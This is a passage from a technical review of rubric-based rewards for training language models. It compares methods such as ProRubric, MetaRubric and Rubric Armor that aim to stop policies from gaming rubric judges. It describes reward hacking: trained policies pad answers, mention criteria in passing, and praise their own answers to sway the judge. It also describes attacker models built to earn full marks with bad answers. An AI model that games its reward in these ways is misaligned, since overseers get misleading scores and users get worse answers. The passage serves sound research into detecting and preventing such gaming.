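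A short global list probably has too few criteria for dropout. The rubrics in these experiments averaged about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science. With the four-criterion global list of Gunjal and colleagues, the method could drop only one criterion at a time, because it must keep at least three. A quarter of the time it would drop the criterion on factual errors, and a clear, complete and false answer could then get full marks. Even with long rubrics, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none (27.7 against 28.2). The researchers think the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. They suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but didn't test this. A global list would need that exemption, and probably many more criteria.

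Concentrating the reward on fewer criteria may make gaming worse. The researchers also tried a simplified version of POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers to a prompt differ most. The 8B medical policy then averaged 27.0, below the ordinary run, though this isn't a full test of POW3R.

### Making related criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents ProRubric, a method meant to stop an answer from making up for a missed critical criterion by meeting easy ones. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For a medical question, the stages might be ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding what the patient should do next. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group.

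In the car accident example, the weighted sum gave 0.56 to answer A, which listed the urgent warning signs, and 0.71 to answer B, which didn't. Grouping the same four criteria reverses the order:

| Group | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists urgent warning signs, and avoids giving one certain diagnosis | 19 | met | not met |
| States that the pain followed an accident, and describes whiplash or muscle strain as common | 15 | not met | met |
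| **Score** | **34** | **19/34 = 0.56** | **15/34 = 0.44** |

The scores depend heavily on the choice of groups. If the warning signs were grouped with the accident, and the diagnosis with whiplash, A would score 0 and B would score 16/34, or 0.47.

Grouping criteria changes how much reward the policy gains by learning each one. If the policy meets the rest of a group half the time, learning the last criterion adds an average of half the group's weight to the reward, but it adds almost nothing if the policy almost never meets the rest.

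ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description that ends with a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care. An answer that fails in that way gets no credit for the group, whatever else it contains. The judge returns one verdict per group.

The editing test described earlier, run on the untrained model's answers, shows how this changes the reward. The figures are changes in reward on a 100-point scale, where a harmless paraphrase changes the reward by about one point.

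| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same wording, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommends a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Leaves out the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping removed nearly all the extra reward for mentioning things in passing, but only ProRubric clearly penalized the needless test. Leaving out the key advice still lowers the reward surprisingly little.

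The training evidence is stronger for this remedy than for any other here because each result comes from three seeds. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness ended at 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, and coverage rose from 32.1 to 35.0. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness rose from 29.5 to 45.8. Most of the medical benefit comes from grouping the criteria, since the original criteria did nearly as well when grouped without rewriting. Rewriting mattered more in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and changing only how the original criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2.

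The ProRubric policy still scored much lower on appropriateness than the untrained 4B model, which scored 54.1. The scores for each group are added together, so the policy can still raise its reward by adding material to satisfy another group. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, about three times the length of the untrained model's. Merging everything into one group would remove this incentive, but when the researchers tried it, about two-thirds of the sets of answers compared in training got identical rewards. The policy therefore learned less, reaching coverage of 33.5 with almost the same appropriateness.

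ProRubric also makes the judge's task harder. In the Scale AI experiments, the most common judge error was passing a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it, and each ProRubric group is a large compound criterion. A team could instead have the judge check each criterion separately and have a program apply the all-or-nothing rule. But if the judge were right about each criterion 95% of the time, with independent errors, a perfect answer would pass a group of eight criteria only 66% of the time.

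Doubao-mini was the judge during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the final scores. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the methods almost identically, which makes an error shared by the judges less likely, though doctors didn't grade the policies' answers. Grouping takes one round of text generation per prompt before training. The researchers didn't measure the change in judging cost.

This remedy works best for long prompt-specific rubrics. Putting four global criteria into two groups would leave at most four possible scores and produce many ties. Global criteria can still limit when other criteria earn credit. In Goel and colleagues' training method, violating a general guideline cancels the credit for a prompt-specific criterion.

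The same experiments also suggest that developers of a medical assistant should consider training without a rubric reward. A 4B policy trained to imitate example answers from RubricHub scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model and every policy trained on a rubric reward. Its overall HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's (35.1 against 34.7). But imitation requires good example answers, and its results in science were mixed. It gave the 8B model the best score of any method on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, but lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond from 42.9 to 31.0, while ProRubric raised it to 50.0.

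### Changing the rubric as the policy changes

A fixed rubric becomes less useful during training because the policy learns to meet many of its criteria almost every time and develops faults that the rubric's writers did not foresee.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets the same score as one that only explains the test, so the rubric can't discourage such remarks if the policy starts adding them everywhere. The paper also cites *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), which found that policies learned to praise their own answers as highly relevant and often convinced the judge.

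One remedy is to add criteria during training. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. The model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. About eight remain after duplicates are removed, and these count toward the reward alongside the original rubric.

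They justify this with a bound on how far training on an incomplete rubric can go wrong:

**error in the policy update ≤ sensitivity of the policy × total weight of the missing criteria**

Sensitivity here means how much the probabilities of the policy's answers change when its parameters change. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit, but only if the criterion describes something that matters. The argument also depends on the judge applying every criterion correctly, so it doesn't cover gaming through judge errors.

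They tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written rubrics. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks use a judge to compare the policy's answers with another model's. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The last column shows the score on human-written rubrics for new prompts. In the bottom row, "the earlier version" is the policy just before the current one.

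| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 61.0 |
| With fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 59.4 |
| With new criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 62.9 |
| With new criteria from pairs of answers | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 63.2 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers did best on every measure, but correcting for length shrinks the improvement on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 2.4. Much of the gain may therefore come from longer answers, which a policy gaming its rubric also tends to write. Rezaei and colleagues didn't compare the training judge with a stronger one as training went on, so their results show a better policy but don't establish that it gamed the rubric less.

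Comparing pairs of answers can also miss a fault that both share, such as self-praise. Comparing against the initial model's answers is better for finding habits that developed slowly, but it can't reveal faults that model already had.

Three passes through 1,500 prompts would need 36,000 comparisons, plus the extra answers to compare, and the judge has to apply nearly twice as many criteria. Updating a global list would take far fewer comparisons, because a few hundred could inform criteria for every prompt. Many of the added criteria, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration", would suit a global list anyway.

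Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric changes both the judging and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer fulfills the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. In the stent example, an answer that never asks where the patient lives should get no credit for that criterion, even if its remarks about regional guidelines are sensible. Padding and unsupported claims lower the whole reward. The policy also earns credit if a small model can answer factual questions using only the policy's answer.

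MetaRubric periodically shifts weight by at most 20% toward the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, and it rewords ambiguous criteria. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". By the end of the HealthBench run, it had changed 45% of the criteria.

The next table gives accuracy scores on HealthBench Hard. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

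| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 4.24 | 11.23 |
| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 10.56 | 7.15 | 13.07 |
| Dr. GRPO | 13.28 | 9.72 | 14.94 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 | 10.34 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but Dr. GRPO did almost as well without revising anything. The differences between MetaRubric and Dr. GRPO are too small to interpret with one seed per run. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between answers, so changing that step might be a simpler remedy, but this experiment wasn't designed to test that.

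The revised rubric also doesn't seem to be better in general. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh Qwen3-4B on MetaRubric's final rubric, the model scored 9.04, below the 10.56 from ordinary GRPO. They suggest that the benefit comes from the sequence of revisions, because criteria adjusted to the mistakes of a policy late in training may be a poor guide for an untrained one. If so, teams can't revise a rubric once and reuse the final version.

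The revisions may also preserve the judge's mistakes. MetaRubric accepts a new wording only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out answers, but GPT-5.4-mini serves as both the reference panel and the training judge. In the deletion test described earlier, this model usually still gave credit for content that had been removed. A wording can therefore pass by matching the panel's errors. A different model, GPT-5.5, scored the HealthBench test, but PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, is a more independent check. MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO on PubMedQA by 6.0 to 20.4 points, but beat Dr. GRPO by only 0.4 to 1.8.

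### Repairing the rubric before training

It would be cheaper to find a flaw before the policy learns to exploit it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for flaws in each model-written rubric in four steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion but do the task badly.
2. The judge checks whether the answer really gets full marks.
3. Another model confirms that the answer has a serious defect.
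4. A repair model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria are still valid.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion on location.

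Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics scored the better of two existing answers higher, across nine sets of pairs. Unrepaired rubrics did so 70.1% of the time on average, and repaired ones 77.1%. Repair helped much less when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer, with an average of 71.7%. The repaired rubrics weren't much longer, growing from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one set of tests.

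Chasing the Tail was the best competing method, at 74.0%. Fan and Yoon describe it as helping rubrics distinguish between high-quality answers. This matters most late in training, when nearly all answers score near the top and small judging errors can determine what GRPO reinforces.

Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. Their repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Chasing the Tail was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval (40.0 against 39.6), but the repaired rubrics led 33.6 to 31.9 after the correction for length. Yang and colleagues reasonably call this indirect evidence of less gaming. It suggests that the policy relied less on length, but they don't report how the training judge's scores compared with a stronger judge's during training.

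Some errors could also pass every check because the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects, repaired the rubrics and reviewed the repairs. If it treats a false medical claim as true, it won't flag an answer containing that claim as a successful attack. GPT-4.1-mini checked the attacks against the rubrics, and the closely related GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies, so these two may also share preferences.

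The repairs happen only once, but they take many calls. If the judge checks four or five criteria separately, a round with a successful attack takes about 13 calls, and seven such rounds take about 90. For 20,000 prompts, that would be up to 1.8 million calls, not far below the 2.4 million estimated earlier for grading 16 answers to each prompt. This method should suit a global list well, because a team could attack the same list hundreds of times on different prompts and have experts confirm the defects, but Yang and colleagues tested only prompt-specific rubrics.

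### Adding general penalties

Prompt-specific rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes, so a few shared penalties can cover common tricks that these rubrics leave out. *Rubric Dropout* reports that RIFL, a training method from the AdvancedIF project, adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. Someone has to write these criteria only once, and the judge has only a few more to check.

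The closest test among these studies had mixed results. When Rezaei and colleagues added fixed general requirements to the human-written rubrics, the ordinary AlpacaEval score fell by 2.0 points, but the length-controlled score rose by 2.3 and the Arena-Hard score by 1.4. This pattern would make sense if the requirements discouraged padding. The score on human-written rubrics fell by 1.6 points, perhaps because those rubrics reward extra content. In a separate run on expert science and mathematics questions, adding the general requirements raised all four test scores, by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

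General penalties work only against faults that somebody has thought of and the judge can recognize. Self-praise should be fairly easy to recognize, because the judge can find the sentence that contains it. Needless complexity is harder, as the research plans in Goel and colleagues' experiment showed. A program can enforce some rules, such as a length limit, without a judge. But a rule that is easy to enforce may not address the real problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, limiting answer length made the medical answers 42% shorter but barely raised appropriateness.

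## Can shared and prompt-specific criteria be combined?

A rubric can combine shared and prompt-specific criteria, and the combination is probably better than either kind alone, though few experiments have tested this. In the research-planning experiment by Goel and colleagues, training on both kinds produced a better policy than training on only one. Existing designs differ in where the shared part comes from and whether it consists of finished criteria or only rules for writing them.

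### A shared core with additions for each question

Chen and colleagues built the rubrics for their legal benchmark, *LEXRUBRIC*, in two layers. Legal experts first agreed on eight standards for recurring situations, such as an urgent procedural risk, a missing fact or an unclear jurisdiction. Each standard distinguishes several cases. Under the standard on missing information, for example, an answer should ask for more facts only when a key one is absent. The experts then wrote a rubric for each question, combining general criteria based on the standards with criteria specific to its facts and legal issues.

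The researchers seem to have applied the standards selectively. The 473 questions based on real users' queries have 489 criteria on ethics and safety, while the 176 exam-style questions have only 11. But they didn't test the benchmark with either layer removed, so it's unclear how much each one contributes. They also don't say how much of the $154,000 annotation cost was spent on the standards.

One of their printed questions can show how layers divide the grading. A car owner mortgages the car to B, who registers the mortgage. The owner later hands the car to C as a pledge, another form of security for a debt. D then repairs the car and keeps it because nobody has paid the bill, which gives D a lien. If somebody sells the car, who gets paid first? According to the rubric, Chinese law puts D first, B second and C third.

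The table adapts some criteria from the published rubric and adds a few invented ones. The layers are also invented; the published rubric labels its criteria by type of quality instead.

| Layer | Criteria | Error it catches | Change that affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global: every question | Answers the question directly, without irrelevant material | Adds two pages on the history of mortgages | The company adopts a new house style |
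| Group-level: questions about competing claims to one asset | Explains when each claim took effect; advises checking the registration records | Assumes that B's registration is valid | The government replaces the register |
| Prompt-specific: this question | Ranks D first, B second and C third; penalty for placing D below B or C | Ranks B above D | Lawmakers put registered mortgages ahead of repair liens |

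An answer that ranks B above D can still pass the other two layers if it is short, relevant and careful about dates and records. As with the bicarbonate dose, a global correctness criterion would help only if the judge knew the rule.

The group-level rubric could also state the rule itself, that a lien comes first and that a mortgage and a pledge rank by the date of registration or delivery. The judge could then catch the same mistake in answers to any question of this type, including new ones without their own rubric. But it would have to apply the rule to the facts of each case, which is harder than checking an order the rubric already gives.

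If lawmakers changed the rule, the team could edit one group-level criterion, but it would also have to correct any prompt-specific criterion that gives the old order. Keeping both versions therefore makes grading easier but maintenance harder.

### Inheriting criteria from a job

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FinProBench*, use group-level rubrics as the starting point for grading financial work. They cover 57 jobs, from equity analyst to insurance actuary, and build the rubrics in four steps:

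1. The researchers collect at least 20 documents written by people who do the job.
2. A language model lists the professional standards that each document follows, and the method keeps those found in at least 60% of the documents.
3. The model turns these standards into a rubric for the job.
4. For each new task, it adds criteria for that task's data and constraints.

Finished task rubrics have a median of 43 criteria. On average, 64.7% of a task rubric's criteria come from the job's rubric, so a rubric with 43 criteria would have about 28 inherited ones and 15 new ones.

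Wang and colleagues estimate that this cuts the time to build a task rubric from about four hours to 35 minutes. Inheritance probably doesn't explain the whole saving, because if the time depended only on the number of new criteria, four hours would fall to about 85 minutes. The first release also has 20 tasks for 20 different jobs, so none of its job rubrics has been reused for a second task yet.

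The evidence for the content of the shared layer is better. For each job, the researchers compared a rubric based on documents with one that a model wrote from the task prompt alone, keeping the number of criteria comparable. They measured the share of standards from a separate set of documents that each rubric covered. For 30 jobs that use common types of document, such as research reports, coverage was 90.7% with documents and 89.2% without. For 27 jobs with more specialized formats, it was 99.1% with documents and 78.0% without.

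Shared criteria drawn from real work therefore seem most useful where a model can't predict the profession's conventions. But this test measures the rubrics' content, not their grading accuracy.

The job rubrics also allow a fairer comparison between people and AI systems. Each task rubric draws on one practitioner's document, so that document would almost automatically outscore the AI systems' work. Wang and colleagues therefore used only the job rubrics, which came from other documents, for their main comparison. The human documents averaged 73.7 out of 100, and three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping margins of error. Language models did all the grading, with no independent check by practitioners. The comparison left out the task-specific criteria, so it doesn't show whether adding them improves grading.

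### Distilling a general list from single comparisons

A team can also start with criteria for individual prompts and reduce them to a global list. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of answers where one is known to be better. For each pair, Qwen3-32B writes criteria that explain the preference. It then judges the pair with those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises the criteria, up to ten times.

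This produces many overlapping criteria. To choose among them, the method converts each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects the criteria that add the most new information to the list:

**information = ½ × ln det(I + EᵀE ÷ (ε² × number of criteria))**

E contains the vectors, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance set to 0.5. If every vector has length 1, a list with one criterion scores 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the score unchanged, while adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning raises it to 1.10. The formula measures variety but not importance, so the earlier check against human preferences has to remove bad criteria.

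The method processes ten pairs at a time and stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new. It stopped after only 70 pairs, leaving about 60 criteria. A model then grouped these under five headings, including factual accuracy and clear presentation.

The next table gives the judges' average accuracy on four benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the better answer. Inverse Constitutional AI is an earlier method that also derives written principles from preferences.

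| Judge | No rubric | Inverse Constitutional AI | Distilled rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.84 | 84.45 | 84.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.95 | 85.55 | 84.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.47 | 83.54 | 86.26 |

The distilled rubric clearly beats no rubric. On RewardBench 2, one of the four benchmarks, it raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's score from 74.37% to 80.91%, and the result varied little when Xie and colleagues repeated the process with five different samples of pairs. The distilled rubric's advantage over the earlier method is less consistent, since the earlier method did better with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

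The 80.91% is also higher than the 78.20% scored by Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size that learned to score answers from 26 million pairs. This is impressive for 70 pairs, but the rubric judge took a majority vote over ten attempts at each question, so it takes more compute to run. Another Skywork model of similar size scored 86.50%.

A distilled list also loses the details of each prompt. With the list, the 32-billion-parameter judge reached only 52.5% on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, up from 46.9% without a rubric. The list requires the judge to enforce every explicit constraint, but the judge still has to find and check those constraints, which a prompt-specific rubric could list.

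### Writing new criteria under fixed principles

In the Open Rubric System, described earlier, the shared layer is a guide for writing criteria. Jia and colleagues combine general principles with optional ones for a particular domain, such as creative writing. People review the domain principles before adding them. The judge then handles each pair of answers in four steps:

1. It lists the important differences between the two answers.
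2. It writes weighted criteria for those differences, following the principles.
3. It compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 if the first is much worse to 2 if it is much better.
4. A program calculates the weighted average.

Suppose one answer to the car question ranks D first but gives no reasons, and another explains its reasoning well but ranks B first. The judge might give the correct order a weight of 5 and the explanation a weight of 3. If it scores the first answer 2 on order and −1 on explanation, the weighted average is (5 × 2 − 3 × 1) ÷ 8, or about 0.9 in favor of the first answer.

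Jia and colleagues changed parts of the system to see which ones matter. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on a set of about 1,200 Chinese preference pairs, with Qwen3-235B as the judge.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Criteria written before seeing the answers | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Answers visible, but no list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
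| First draft of the general principles | 85.4 | 74.6 |
| No domain principles | – | 80.9 |

The shared principles and the prompt-specific criteria both affect accuracy. Reverting to the first draft of the principles lowered accuracy slightly more than writing the criteria without seeing the answers did. The domain principles added only 1.4 points, or about 17 pairs, which could be due to chance.

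A policy that Jia and colleagues trained with the system averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for one trained with an ordinary reward model that gives each answer a single score. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2. Grading took 45% of the time in each training step, even with 128 processors reserved for the judge.

During training, the Open Rubric System saves calls by comparing each answer with one answer drawn at random from the same group. It writes new criteria for each comparison, so two answers can get different scores partly because the judge used different criteria for them. A rubric written once per prompt avoids this problem. Experts can also check such a rubric before training, whereas with the Open Rubric System they can check only the principles in advance.

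### Written for one prompt, but general in content

A rubric can be written anew for each prompt and still contain nothing specific to that prompt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a system called Rubric-ARM. One model writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and another uses it to choose between two answers. Both start from Qwen3-8B and first learn to imitate examples.

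The two models then take turns training, each staying fixed while the other trains. The judge earns a reward for choosing the answer that the training data marks as better. The rubric writer earns 1 if its rubric leads the judge to that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The judge goes first because the writer's early rubrics vary a lot, and an untrained judge would make the writer's reward even noisier.

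This reward does not require a rubric to mention the prompt's subject. Xu and colleagues give factual correctness, tone and presentation as examples of what a criterion can cover. A rubric with only those three criteria would suit almost any request, yet it would earn full reward whenever the judge chose correctly. It would count as prompt-specific because it was newly written for that prompt, even though its content was general. Conversely, thousands of questions can share a criterion with specific content, such as the rule that a lien comes before a mortgage.

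If a rubric writer keeps producing the same broad criteria for different prompts, its rubrics may offer little advantage over a global list, which matters when comparing experiments. A simple test would be to swap rubrics between prompts at random. If the judge stays just as accurate, the rubrics contain little that is specific to their prompts.

Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7% over earlier methods on judging benchmarks. Since the rubric-writing model and the judge were trained together, the gain doesn't show how much the rubrics improved. The rubric-writing model may also have learned wording that suits this judge and would help another judge less.

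### How much should each layer count?

The simplest way to combine shared and prompt-specific criteria is to put them all in one weighted sum, as the legal benchmark does. The set with more total points then has more influence on the score, even if nobody intended it. For example, if a financial task has 28 inherited criteria and 15 new ones, all worth one point, the inherited criteria account for about 65% of the available points.

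| Answer | Inherited criteria met | New criteria met | One weighted sum | Half the score for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 of 28 | 5 of 15 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| B | 18 of 28 | 13 of 15 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Answer A is a polished document that misses most of what the task required, but the weighted sum gives it the same score as B. Scoring each layer separately and averaging the two results makes the choice of weights visible. No study cited here tests which weighting works best, and the equal split is only an example.

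A saturated criterion has almost no effect in training, so the shared layer will probably lose influence as the policy learns the general requirements. It can regain influence if the policy later picks up a bad habit and some answers start failing a criterion that nearly all of them used to pass. A team should therefore be careful about deleting a shared criterion just because it has saturated.

Another option is to keep some requirements outside the weighted average. The Open Rubric System has a program check requirements such as length and format, and adds the result to the judge's score:

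**reward = weighted preference + γ × (checks passed − checks failed)**

Here γ sets how much the checks count. With γ at 0.5, failing a check instead of passing it lowers the score by 1 point, on a preference scale that runs from −2 to 2. Five checks can have up to five times as much influence as one, so a team might want to divide their total by the number of checks.

Shared rules can also veto credit for prompt-specific criteria, as Goel and colleagues' general guidelines did. A veto suits safety rules better than style rules, because a judge's mistake on a shared rule can cancel credit throughout the answer.

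### When the layers conflict

A common conflict is between a general demand for brevity and a prompt that needs a long answer. Suppose a global criterion gives 5 points for staying under 200 words, but a good answer to the car question needs 300 words to earn another 20 points from the prompt-specific criteria. The policy scores higher by giving up the 5 points, which is probably the right choice, but it then loses no more points for writing 1,000 words.

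A penalty that grows with length would still give the policy some incentive to be brief, but it would treat easy and difficult questions alike. The legal experts' standard on depth avoids this by requiring a concise answer to some questions and a detailed analysis of others, so the person writing the rubric has to decide which kind each question is.

Defining brevity by content instead of word count also helps. The rubric that Xie and colleagues distilled requires each sentence to add new information and, separately, the answer to cover every major part of the prompt. A long answer can meet both requirements if none of its sentences are padding.

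Some evidence suggests that this works in training. Xie and colleagues used their rubric to label pairs of answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the better ones. Correcting for style raised the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 54.2% to 57.0%, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on long or heavily formatted answers. For a model trained with a Skywork reward model, style correction lowered the win rate from 55.1% to 50.3%. But the Skywork figures come from a different paper, so other differences in training could explain part of the contrast.

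Some conflicts need an order of priority. If the user asks for a one-sentence answer, it is unreasonable for a prompt-specific criterion to require an explanation of every claim. The distilled rubric puts the user's explicit constraints above stylistic preferences, which is a sensible default, though a safety warning may still have to override a length limit. When a constraint rules out a criterion, the judge should leave that criterion out of the total so that the answer doesn't lose points for following instructions.

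The published rubric for the car question may conflict with the experts' shared standard on communication, which calls for answers that suit the reader. The printed answer ranks the three creditors correctly and explains why, but gets no credit for three criteria that require article numbers from the Civil Code. A lawyer would probably want those numbers, but the car's owner may not need them. To deduct those points fairly, the rubric would have to account for who is asking.

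Layers can also count the same fault twice. An answer that ranks B above D would fail both a global criterion on legal accuracy and the prompt-specific criterion on the order. Chen and colleagues tell their experts not to assess the same legal point more than once within a rubric. That rule is harder to enforce when different people write the layers, so somebody has to check the combined rubric. Grading a known good answer can reveal conflicts between layers as well as reversed penalties. If the answer can't satisfy every layer at once, at least one criterion probably doesn't suit the prompt.
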